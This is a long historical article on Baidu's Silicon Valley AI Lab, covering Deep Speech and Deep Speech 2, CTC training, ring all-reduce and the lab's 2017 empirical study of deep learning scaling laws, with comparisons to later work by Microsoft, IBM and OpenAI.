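# Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab: Deep Speech and the First Broad Measurements of Deep Learning Scaling

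## The founding of the lab and the ideas it started from

Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, opened its Silicon Valley AI Lab (SVAIL) in Sunnyvale, California, in May 2014. People in machine learning remember the lab for building Deep Speech, a family of speech recognisers that learned from recordings and transcripts with few hand-designed components, and for publishing a broad set of measurements in 2017 of how a system's error falls as its training data grows. OpenAI's better-known "scaling laws" came out in January 2020, after both of the lab's founding leaders had left Baidu.

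### A third lab for Baidu Research

Baidu announced the lab on 16 May 2014, at the opening of a new research and development centre in Sunnyvale. In the same announcement, Baidu (2014) appointed Andrew Ng chief scientist and put him in charge of Baidu Research, which then had three labs: the new one, the Beijing Deep Learning Lab and the Beijing Big Data Lab. Ng was a Stanford professor who had founded Google's deep learning team, Google Brain, and co-founded the online-course company Coursera.

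Adam Coates, aged 32, directed the Sunnyvale lab. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), he had worked with Ng since 2002, when he joined a project on remote-controlled helicopters as a Stanford student, and he left a postdoctoral post to follow Ng to Baidu. An early hire was Bryan Catanzaro, a graphics chip architect and former Nvidia researcher. Ng wanted 70 people in the lab by the end of 2015, including computer systems engineers as well as AI researchers. Baidu had opened a smaller Silicon Valley lab in 2013, and a former director of that lab said its 30 or so senior engineers and scientists were all Chinese. The company's leaders hoped that Ng and Coates would attract a wider range of people.

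Accounts of the founding give two budget figures. The San Jose Mercury News's *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup, hires Andrew Ng* (2014) reported that Baidu planned to invest $300 million in expanding the lab, which would have up to 200 employees. Three months later, MIT Technology Review reported that the $300 million would be spent over five years and would also fund a development office on the same floor, so only part of it was for research. Kantrowitz (2025) writes in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that Baidu had given Ng a $100 million budget to research and deploy AI. The article profiles Amodei, who joined the lab in November 2014 and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, but it gives neither a period nor a source for the budget. The $100 million could be the research share of the $300 million, or a budget for all three labs. The $300 million figure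 is better supported because more than one outlet reported it at the time.

### The bet on scale

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each artificial "neuron" takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer of neurons. Ng told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that such a neuron captures a minuscule fraction of what a biological one does. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and the number of parameters is the network's size. Training begins with arbitrary values for the parameters. A computer runs examples from a collection, the training set, through the network and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the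 error (the gradient), moves all the parameters a little that way, and repeats the process many times. In supervised learning each example comes with the right answer, such as a recording with its transcript, while in unsupervised learning the examples come without answers.

Most of this work is multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers), and the individual products do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few fast, versatile cores, while a graphics processor (GPU), designed to draw images, has hundreds of simpler ones and can compute many of those products at once.

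Ng's group at Stanford made early use of graphics processors. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) argued that slow training limited researchers to small networks or few examples, and that greater scale might itself help considerably. As evidence they cited language modelling and spelling correction, where simple models had beaten more complex ones just because researchers could train them on far more text. They wanted to train networks with 100 million parameters, while the recent ones they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million.

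Their graphics card had 240 cores, but keeping them busy took some care. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, only 0.5% of which was spent on the multiplication itself. The rest was spent moving numbers between main memory and the card. So the researchers kept the parameters on the card throughout training and brought in examples in large chunks. The card then ran 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU, with the largest gains on the largest networks. For one network of 45 million parameters, processing a million examples took about 29 minutes instead of more than a day. A design that broke the work into many small matrices ran only about ten times as fast as on the CPU.

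Ng recalls that this was a fringe position. In a letter to readers, *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* (2024), he writes that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio, one of the leading researchers on neural networks, advised him to invent algorithms and not to bet on scaling. Ng was most convinced by a chart by Coates and Honglak Lee, which he presented in 2010. It showed that across a range of models, the larger versions were more accurate. Ng wrote the letter long after scaling had succeeded, and hindsight may have affected his memory. But the argument is in the 2009 paper, and in a September 2015 interview, *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015), he was already describing the view as unpopular in academia.

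In 2010, according to a profile in Time, Ng proposed to Google's leaders that the company train neural networks with vast amounts of data and computing power. The best-known result of the team that followed appeared in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), which Ng co-authored and which was presented at a conference in 2012. The network had a billion parameters, when other large networks had around 10 million. The team trained it on 10 million unlabelled still frames, each from a different YouTube video, to reconstruct each image from the network's own internal description of it. A penalty favoured descriptions that used few active features.

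Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. Each copy of the network took up 169 machines. Five copies trained on different portions of the data and sent their parameter updates to shared servers without waiting for each other, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy.

After training, one neuron responded to human faces. Le and colleagues could use that neuron alone to tell faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. When they removed images with detectable faces from the training set and trained again, the best neuron reached only 72.5%, so the network had learned the pattern from the faces in the videos. The team did use labelled test pictures at the end, to find the best neuron and set its threshold.

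Few laboratories could spare 1,000 machines. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment at Stanford with parts that anyone could buy. "COTS" stands for "commodity off-the-shelf" and "HPC" for "high-performance computing", the building and programming of supercomputers. Ng and Catanzaro were co-authors. The cluster had 16 servers with four Nvidia GTX 680 GPUs each, 64 in all.

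The obstacle was the time needed to send data between machines. If every GPU holds a full copy of a network with 250 million parameters, it can compute a gradient in milliseconds per image, but sending that gradient to another machine over ordinary Ethernet takes at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues therefore connected the servers with InfiniBand, a much faster kind of link used in supercomputing. They also divided each network among the GPUs, so that each GPU handled one region of the image and fetched from the others only the values it lacked. With this system they could train a network with a billion parameters on three machines in a couple of days, and one with 11.2 billion on all 16 machines in about three days. MIT Technology Review put the cost of roughly matching Google's system at $20,000, a fiftieth of the original system's cost.

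The best neurons for detecting faces and cats were less accurate in a network of 11.2 billion parameters than in one of 1.8 billion. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.5% for faces and from 73.0% to 69.4% for cats. In the week after the lab opened, Coates said in *Three Questions with the Man Leading Baidu's New AI Effort* (Simonite, 2014) that it was now possible to run networks "larger than we know what to do with", and that the lab would build a framework for experiments big enough to find out which algorithms helped.

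This result was awkward for people who believed in scale. In Ng's favourite analogy, as he gave it to Harris, the computer is a rocket engine and data is the fuel, and a huge engine with a tiny amount of fuel won't reach orbit. By that reasoning, the 11-billion-parameter network may have had too little data, since it had the same 10 million images as the smaller one. Coates and colleagues instead pointed to an architecture that had hardly changed since Google's network and to settings they had not tuned much. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations because they never varied the amount of data.

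### Researchers and systems engineers in one lab

A second lesson of the 2013 project was that a team needed expertise in both chips and neural networks. The first version of the GPU code ran at 300 billion operations a second on chips capable of more than a trillion, and Coates and colleagues remarked that writing fast code for such chips was hard without expert knowledge of each design. They sped up the code by changing the network, grouping the neurons into blocks so that every neuron in a block took its input from the same patch of the image. This turned an irregular calculation into ordinary matrix multiplications and raised the speed of the main operations to between 700 and 900 billion a second. Such a fix requires knowing the chip and having a good idea of which changes will not harm the network.

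Ng and Coates divided the Sunnyvale lab into teams. A deep learning team designed the networks for Deep Speech and a high-performance computing team built the systems that trained them, with production and product teams working alongside, Coates told RE•WORK, a conference organiser, in January 2016. Catanzaro led the computing team. In The Next Platform's *Baidu's Chief Scientist on Intersection of Supercomputing, Machine Learning*, Ng said he wanted that team to work out the fundamental limits on a computation and then see how close it could get to them. He wanted this because training a new speech model could take a week or more in 2014, and he hoped to halve that time so the lab could try more ideas in a year.

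What the founders lacked was a rule for how much improvement to expect. The chart of 2010 showed larger models doing better, but a manager deciding whether to pay for ten times as many recordings needs a number. A power law would supply one. It is a relation of the form

error = a × (data)^b

where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The exponent b is negative when error falls as data grows. Suppose b is −0.3. Ten times the data then multiplies the error by 10^−0.3, which is almost exactly one half. A system with 16% error after 1,000 hours of recordings would have 8% after 10,000 hours and 4% after 100,000. The improvement never stops, but every halving costs ten times as much data as the one before. Small differences in the exponent matter a lot: at −0.1, ten times the data removes only about a fifth of the error, and halving it takes roughly a thousand times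 the data.

A power law plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes is a straight line with slope b. If the line holds, a few small experiments are enough to predict the result of a large one. Only measurement can show whether it holds, and the lab set out to measure this in its 2017 study.

### How computers recognised speech in 2014

Ng and Coates at first described their main goal as unsupervised learning, in which software learns without labels. But the lab's first big project, speech recognition, used supervised learning, with recordings that people had transcribed. By 2015 Ng was telling Harris that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning. Coates told Simonite (2015), in *35 Innovators Under 35*, that the lab chose speech because its mission was to affect at least 100 million people, and many in China were about to use the internet for the first time through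 a phone.

A standard recogniser of the time had three main parts. An acoustic model took short slices of sound and estimated which phonemes, the basic speech sounds such as the "th" in "thin", the speaker was producing. A pronunciation dictionary, largely the work of human experts, listed the phonemes that make up each word. A language model, which engineers trained separately on written text, estimated how likely a sequence of words was in the first place. The recogniser then searched for the word sequence W that made the product

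P(audio | W) × P(W)

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability of the sound given the words, which came from the acoustic model and the dictionary; the second came from the language model. "Their" and "there" sound alike, so only the second factor can choose between them. Greg Diamos, a founding member of the lab, says in Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024) that language models served "basically as a spell check".

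Engineers score speech recognition systems by word error rate, which is the number of words replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the system transcribes it as "turn of the kitchen", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is two in five, or 40%.

Some speech products already used neural networks. MIT Technology Review dates their first use in Baidu's voice search to November 2012 and reports that errors fell by a quarter. Diamos remembers that the search engine's recogniser still used no deep learning when the lab began, though the magazine's account was written much closer to the events. Either way, the usual practice was to improve one part of the pipeline and leave the rest unchanged. Coates thought this was the real difficulty. He told RE•WORK that a system made of good parts could still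 give disappointing results because the parts were so hard to fit together, especially for speech in a noisy room or with a heavy accent, and that improving a leading system took years of specialised experience.

Ng had a more basic objection. He told Garling that phonemes were "a human construct", which linguists had invented to describe language, and that he had learned to speak English long before anyone taught him what a phoneme was. If so, a recogniser might not need them, and a single network could learn to map audio directly to text. The lab planned to use this approach, called end-to-end, for Deep Speech, which it began in late 2014. Coates recalled that people outside Baidu doubted whether the lab could find enough data, whether the networks would be too big to run for real users, and whether a method developed on English would work for Mandarin.

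## Deep Speech and the tools built to train it, 2014 to 2017

*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, December 2014) described the lab's first speech recogniser. A year later the lab published a much larger one, which works in much the same way but has more layers.

### From sound to letters

The computer first turns the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. Deep Speech measured this over 20-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, so one second of speech became about 100 columns of numbers.

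Convolutional layers come next. Each one slides a small set of weights along the spectrogram, so it can detect a pattern wherever it occurs. In Deep Speech 2 the weights slide across pitch as well as time, which helps because people's voices differ in pitch. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) reports that errors on noisy speech fell by 24% when three layers that slid across both time and pitch replaced a single layer that slid only across time.

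Recurrent layers then combine the new input at each time step with their own output from the step before, so earlier sounds affect how they process the current one. The lab's layers also ran a second pass from the end of the recording to the start, since later sounds can help identify earlier ones. The 2014 network had one such layer and the best 2015 network had seven. These layers are the hardest part to speed up because each step needs the output of the previous one.

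The last layer gives a probability for each character at each time step. In English the characters are the 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank", which stands for no new character. The final English version of Deep Speech 2 used pairs of letters to reduce the number of time steps. The Mandarin version gave probabilities for about 6,000 characters and had no special component for tones.

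A search then looks for the text c with the highest score:

Q(c) = log P(c | audio) + α log P_LM(c) + β × (number of words in c)

The first term comes from the network, the second comes from the language model, and the third offsets the language model's bias toward short transcripts. The researchers chose α and β by testing values on separate recordings. There are too many possible transcripts to score them all, so the program builds transcripts character by character and keeps only the most promising, 500 at a time for English in Deep Speech 2. In one example from 2014, the network alone produced "arther n tickets for the game", and the search changed this to "are there any tickets for the game".

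The "end-to-end" system still relied heavily on a separate language model. One network in Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 14.93% without the language model and 9.52% with it. The language model reduced errors by 48% for a shallower network but by only 36% for this one. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the deeper network had learned more about language from the transcripts.

### Training without knowing when each letter occurs

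A transcript gives the letters of a recording but not their timing, and marking the timing by hand for thousands of hours of audio would take too long. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, lets a network train without those timings. The network outputs one symbol per time step, either a character or a blank. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains that merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks turns this output into text.

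Take three time steps and the word "hi", and write the blank as "_". Five sequences reduce to "hi": hhi, hii, _hi, h_i and hi_. Suppose an untrained network gives these probabilities:

| Time step | h | i | _ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The probability of a sequence is the product of its three entries, so hhi has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108. The other four have probabilities of 0.144, 0.054, 0.108 and 0.072. The total, 0.486, is the probability of "hi". Training changes the parameters to raise this total, so nobody has to specify which of the five sequences should be most probable.

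The blank also keeps double letters apart. Without one between the two l's, "hello" would become "helo". A text of 50 characters over 100 time steps can have almost 10^40 sequences, far too many to list. But whenever two partial sequences are at the same point in the text at the same time step, the computer can add their probabilities and treat them as one from then on. This makes the sum fast enough to compute during training.

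A known weakness of CTC is that, given the audio, it treats the symbol at each time step as independent of the others. Hannun gives the example of a speaker saying "triple A", which could also be transcribed as "AAA". If the first letter is an A, the next is far more likely to be another A than the r in "triple", but CTC cannot represent this dependence. A separate language model partly compensates.

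### The system of 2014

The largest public collection of transcribed English that the lab used had 2,000 hours of speech. The lab recorded another 5,000 hours of 9,600 people reading aloud, which brought the total to more than 7,000 hours. To prepare the network for noise, the researchers mixed in sounds from public videos. They used many short clips, because the network could have memorised a few hours of repeated noise and learned to subtract it. People also change their voices involuntarily in noisy places, so some speakers read with loud noise playing in their headphones. The researchers added new noise in each of 15 to 20 passes through the data, so the network trained on over 100,000 hours of different audio.

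Deep Speech's main result was a word error rate of 16.0% on Hub5'00, a standard test made of telephone conversations, where the best published figure had been 18.4%. But the earlier system had trained on 300 hours of calls and Deep Speech on 2,300. When Hannun and colleagues trained Deep Speech on the same 300 hours, its error rate was 25.9%, so the conventional pipeline was much better with little data. The test has an easier and a harder half. Deep Speech's 19.3% on the harder half implies about 13% on the easier one, where another group had already reached 10.4%.

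The lab also compared Deep Speech with services from Google, Apple, Microsoft and the start-up wit.ai. On noisy recordings, Deep Speech had an error rate of 19.1%, compared with 30.5% for Google's service, the best of the rivals. On clean recordings, both had 6.6%. The lab built this test itself, with ten speakers, and the noisy results cover only the 82 recordings for which every service returned text. A separate experiment is better evidence that the added noise helped. The lab trained two networks on the same 5,000 hours of speech, and the one trained with added noise had an error rate of 22.6% on noisy speech, compared with 28.7% for the other.

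### Deep Speech 2 and the contest with human transcribers

The lab trained its second system on 11,940 hours of English speech and 9,400 hours of Mandarin. Some of this came from long recordings with unreliable transcripts. An earlier network cut these recordings into clips of about seven seconds, and a filter removed clips with doubtful transcripts. For English, the filter reduced the transcript error rate from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the clips. The best English network had 11 layers and 100 million parameters. On an internal test of varied speech, the error rate fell from 24.0% with the first system to 13.6%.

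The same design worked for Mandarin with few changes, which answered one of the doubts Coates had met outside Baidu. Another doubt was whether such networks could serve real users. A layer that processes audio backwards cannot start until the speaker has finished, so for live use the lab trained a forward-only Mandarin network that used only a short stretch of upcoming audio. It got 6.10% of characters wrong, compared with 5.81% for the research version.

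Amodei and colleagues also paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the English tests. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the better transcript counted. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| Test | Deep Speech 2 | Paid transcribers |
|---|---|---|
| News read aloud, 1992 set | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| News read aloud, 1993 set | 4.98 | 8.08 |
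| Audiobooks, clean | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| British, Irish and other Commonwealth accents | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| Non-native European accents | 17.55 | 12.76 |
| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Real background noise | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| Artificially added noise | 45.05 | 31.33 |

The system did better than the human transcribers on three of the four tests of read speech and worse on all the accented and noisy ones, though the result for Indian accents was nearly a tie. Even that result may overstate how well the system compares with people. In his essay *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), Awni Hannun, the first author of the 2014 paper, wrote that the transcribers were probably mostly American and that he expected people from each region to do much better on their own accents.

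Microsoft made a stronger claim in October 2016. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers, on Switchboard, the easier half of Hub5'00, where strangers discuss a set topic. On CallHome, the harder half, where friends and relatives chat, the system's error rate was 11.0% and the transcribers' was 11.3%. To measure the human rate, the researchers included the recordings in a weekly batch of ordinary transcription work without comment.

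IBM's researchers thought 5.9% looked high for humans. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers do the same test and a fourth check their work. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, close to the human result on Switchboard but far behind on CallHome. Saon and colleagues also noted that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data. Microsoft's result therefore shows parity only with busy professionals on one narrow kind of speech. According to the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, Microsoft's speech group acknowledged that parity on one benchmark does not mean parity everywhere.

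Neither company had adopted Baidu's approach. Both combined several networks in a conventional pipeline that used parts of phonemes as its units. IBM tried adding the output of a CTC network to its system. Errors fell, but they fell just as much when the researchers added only that network's input features, so the improvement did not come from CTC.

Hannun's essay lists the remaining problems as accents, noise, several people talking at once, and errors of meaning. If a system transcribes "let's meet up Tuesday" as "let's meet up today", only one word is wrong, but someone misses the meeting. At a 5% error rate, every 20-word sentence could contain such a mistake.

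### Errors and hours of speech

Deep Speech 2 also gave the lab an early measurement of the kind its founders had lacked. Amodei and colleagues trained the same network, with 68 million parameters, on random samples of the English data:

| Hours of speech | Error, regular test (%) | Error, noisy test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
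| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

They described this as a power law in which each tenfold increase in data removes about 40% of the errors. The 40% figure fits only the second half of the table. On the regular test, going from 120 to 1,200 hours cut the error by 53%, and going from 1,200 to 12,000 cut it by 39%. The exponent for a tenfold step is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the new error to the old, which is −0.33 for the first step and −0.21 for the second. A true power law would have the same exponent for both steps, and the error at 12,000 hours would have been about 6.5%. The curve also flattens as data grows on the noisy test, where the exponent goes from −0.35 to −0.23.

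The fixed size of the network is one likely reason. A network with 68 million parameters has limited capacity, and when the lab trained larger ones on the full data, the error fell to 8.44% with 70 million parameters and 7.73% with 100 million. Some errors may also be unavoidable, such as those caused by unintelligible audio or incorrect reference transcripts. Five data points aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

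Halving the final error would take about eight times as much speech at the first exponent and about 26 times as much, or over 300,000 hours, at the second. Amodei and colleagues suspected that new speakers, rooms and microphones would help more than further random samples of the same mixture, and that hours were not the best measure of the data. They did not have the labels to test this.

Dario Amodei had been at the lab for about a month when the first Deep Speech paper came out. He appears in its acknowledgments, for conversations, but not in its author list. He comes first on the second paper because its 34 authors are in alphabetical order. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he recalls asking what would happen if the speech networks had more layers and more data. He noticed that they kept improving, but he "didn't measure things precisely in those days". He told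 Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he was "just fiddling with some dials" and at first assumed the pattern held only for speech.

Amodei told Kantrowitz that the "very smooth trends" in the lab's speech work had a big impact on him. He was speaking about a decade later, and his company depends on scaling, but his account is modest and the published table supports it. By December 2015 the lab had measured the effect of data on one task, and the paper does not show who ran the experiment. The lab's 2017 study examined whether other tasks behaved the same way.

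### Sharing the work among graphics processors

Training one of these networks would have taken three to six weeks on a single GPU, but took three to five days on 8 or 16 GPUs. Each GPU held a full copy of the network and computed a gradient from its own share of the examples. An operation called all-reduce then summed the gradients and sent the result to every GPU.

The obvious way to combine gradients from several GPUs is to send them all to one GPU, which adds them up and sends back the total. For a network with 70 million parameters, each gradient is about 280 megabytes. With 16 GPUs, the one doing the adding would have to receive about 4,200 megabytes from the other 15 at every training step while they waited.

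Ring all-reduce spreads this traffic evenly. The GPUs form a circle, and each divides its gradient into as many pieces as there are GPUs. Each GPU passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to that piece and passes the result on. After one trip round the circle, every GPU holds one piece of the final sum, and a second trip distributes the finished pieces to all of them. If the gradient has size N and there are P GPUs, each sends 2N(P−1)/P in total. The Japanese company Preferred Networks notes that this amount hardly depends on P. In the example, each GPU sends 490 megabytes when there are 8 GPUs and 525 when there are 16, and it would send less than 560 however many there were.

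The lab wrote its own version of all-reduce, which avoided needless copying through the main processor's memory. On 8 GPUs, all-reduce had taken 13.6 hours per pass through the English data with a standard library, and the new version cut this to 41 minutes. Whole training runs became 2.5 times as fast. Because the GPUs worked in sync, repeating a run gave the same result, which Google's earlier system did not guarantee. Amodei and colleagues found this useful for debugging, because a result that changed between runs often meant a serious bug.

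The ring already existed, and Baidu's lab mainly brought it to the attention of people who trained neural networks. When the lab released its code in 2017, insideHPC's *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning* (2017) described the method as well known in supercomputing but underused in deep learning. The article also reported that the lab had trained networks 31 times as fast with 40 GPUs. Engineers at the ride-hailing company Uber built on Baidu's draft version for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. According to *Horovod* (2018), they turned it into a separate package called Horovod, then replaced Baidu's code with Nvidia's faster library.

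The lab moved the CTC calculation from the main processor to the GPU, which saved 95 minutes per pass through the English training data, and released the code as Warp-CTC. Apache MXNet's *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, a tutorial for the deep learning software, refers readers to Baidu's page for a fuller explanation of the method.

In *DeepBench*, Narang (2016) announced the lab's benchmark of the same name, which timed the basic operations of deep learning, such as matrix multiplication, on different chips. A year later, *An update to DeepBench with a focus on deep learning inference* (Narang and Diamos, 2017) extended the benchmark to the running of trained networks, but DeepBench still did not time the training of a whole network. MLPerf, a benchmark that Baidu, Google, several chip makers and university groups launched in 2018, measures how long a system takes to train a network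 to a set accuracy. Diamos was one of its founders.

In *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), researchers from the lab and Nvidia also showed how to train with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Deep Speech 2 already used 16-bit numbers when serving users, but training is harder because very small updates can round to zero. The researchers kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters and scaled up the training error so that small gradients did not round to zero. The method roughly halves the memory needed for most stored numbers, and it became standard practice.

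### Speech recognition since Deep Speech

By 2021 the two most popular benchmarks could show little further progress. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, observed that machines had passed the human error rates on both several years earlier, yet people still understood speech better in most settings. He predicted that papers reporting slightly lower benchmark errors would stop appearing by 2030. The lowest published error rate on Switchboard was 4.3% in 2022, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), and the group that achieved it had warned that most of the test speakers appear in the training data. IBM's George Saon, who had disputed Microsoft's claim in 2017, told Tech Brew (2025) that it was still a mistake to call speech recognition solved. He cited overlapping voices, accents and background noise, all of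 which Hannun had listed in 2017.

Speech training sets have since grown larger than any the lab had. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, more than 50 times the English data used for Deep Speech 2. In 2025 an academic project called OWLS trained speech models with up to 18 billion parameters on as much as 360,000 hours of audio in 150 languages, and found that the error of larger models could be predicted from that of smaller ones.

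The name Deep Speech stayed in use longer outside Baidu than inside it. In 2017 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, released DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser based on the 2014 paper. Mozilla released the last version in December 2020 and archived the project in 2025. Baidu's open-source toolkit, PaddleSpeech, includes a version of Deep Speech 2 alongside newer designs.

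## The 2017 scaling paper and the question of who came first

In December 2017 nine Baidu researchers extended the lab's measurements beyond speech in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). They tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power law of the amount of training data. The exponent differed between tasks but hardly changed with the network's design.

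### How the lab measured a learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's error on unseen examples against the amount of training data. To draw one, the researchers shuffled a dataset so that any portion would resemble the whole, then took subsets that roughly doubled in size (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on). The largest subset was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They tested every network on the same separate set of examples.

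For each task, the researchers took a leading design and removed most of the techniques that keep a network from memorising its examples, because these could hide the effect of size. On the smallest subset, they trained versions of many sizes and kept the one with the lowest error. For the next subset, they used the last result to guess a larger network size, then searched around it. They usually also tried several batch sizes (how many examples the network processes before each update) and learning rates (how far each update moves the parameters). Each point on the curve is therefore the lowest error they found with that amount of data. The study took about 50 years of GPU time, and the longest runs took six weeks.

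The search over network sizes was the main advance on the 2015 speech table, for which the lab had used one network throughout. In speech, a network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. This makes it more likely that the 2015 network's fixed size caused at least part of the flattening in its results. In translation, the error of a network fixed at 17 million parameters followed a power law with an exponent of −0.360 plus a constant, so it fell quickly and then approached a floor. When the researchers chose the best size for each amount of training data, the straight part of the curve was longer but much less steep, with an exponent of −0.128.

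### What the exponents mean

The table gives the main exponents. The last column, which is not in the paper, is calculated from the exponents and ignores irreducible error.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | Loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times as much |
| Language modelling, characters | Loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translation, German to English | Wrong words or word pieces | −0.128 | 225 times |
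| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | Wrong first guess | −0.309 | 9 times |

A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the word or character that came next. A model that always assigned the right word a probability of 1 in 29 would have a loss of 3.37 per word, which was about the best at the time.

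The figure of 36,000 shows how slowly language models improved, but nobody could use it as a plan. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero. Three of the researchers later took 2.48 per word as close to the lower limit for English, based on a 1951 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Half of 3.37 is 1.69, well below that limit.

Comparisons between rows also need care because the measures differ. The image networks learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 categories. When Hestness and colleagues allowed each network five guesses per photograph instead of one, the exponent changed from −0.309 to −0.488, which means that about four times as much data would halve the error.

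Most theoretical work predicted that a model's error would fall in proportion to the amount of training data raised to the power −0.5 or −1. An exponent of −0.5 means that four times the data halves the error, as typically happens when someone estimates how often a coin lands heads by tossing it and counting. Hestness and colleagues found that error fell more slowly, with exponents mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, and they knew of no theory that explained these values.

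"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" divides the learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. On ImageNet this lasted until there were about 25 pictures per category. In the second region, error falls as a power law as the data increases. Finally, the curve should flatten as it nears the irreducible error, which comes from mislabelled examples and from inputs that don't contain enough information to determine the answer. The researchers saw this flattening only in toy problems, but expected it in real tasks too.

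The best network size grew more slowly than the data. For most of the word models, it grew with an exponent of about 0.69, so with ten times the data, the best network had roughly five times the parameters. For images the exponent was 0.573, or a little under four times the parameters.

### Whether a better design changes the slope

Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design moves the learning curve down without making it steeper. If so, researchers can save compute by comparing designs on a small dataset, because the better network there will also be better on a large one. If the slopes differ, the curves may cross, and researchers who rely on the small dataset may pick the wrong design.

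The 2017 paper's evidence covers only a few network designs. For word-level language modeling, the researchers compared two kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory, which has gates that control what it remembers) and the recurrent highway network. In the text they give both the same exponent, −0.0656 to within 1%, but their summary table lists −0.066 for the first and −0.070 for the second. Over the 400-fold range of data they tested, that difference would change the loss by only 2.4%. It matters far more in a long extrapolation, because halving the loss takes 36,000 times the data at the first exponent and 20,000 times at the second. In speech recognition, Deep Speech 2 had an exponent of −0.299 and a rival design had −0.296. For character-level language modeling they changed only the rule for updating the parameters, and for images and translation they tested a single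 family of networks.

The largest runs also tended to end above the line. When the word models began to drift at 10% of their dataset, and the character models at 2%, the researchers tuned them further. Larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap, though the tuned word models still finished on the line or just above it. This extra tuning was reasonable, since each point is supposed to be the best achievable error. But runs that missed the line received more tuning than runs that landed on it, which biases the results toward a straight line. Some of the largest networks also did not fit in a GPU's memory. The results therefore don't rule out that some curves were starting to bend.

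In January 2020, OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) eased that doubt for language. Kaplan and colleagues used up to 16 billion words, about 50 times as many as in Baidu's largest word-level run, and saw no departure from a power law at the upper end. Their networks were transformers, a 2017 design in which each position in a text can draw directly on all the earlier ones.

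Kaplan and colleagues' evidence on architecture is mixed. Transformers of the same size had almost the same loss whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide, as Baidu's claim would suggest. The team also trained LSTMs on the same text. These predicted as well as transformers near the beginning of a passage but did worse later, when there was more earlier text to use. This comparison varied network size, not the amount of data, so it does not test Baidu's claim directly. The transformers' exponent for data was −0.095, steeper than Baidu's −0.066 for LSTMs. But the two teams used different text, and OpenAI's vocabulary had about 50,000 word pieces while Baidu's had 10,000 whole words, so the steeper slope may have nothing to do with the transformer.

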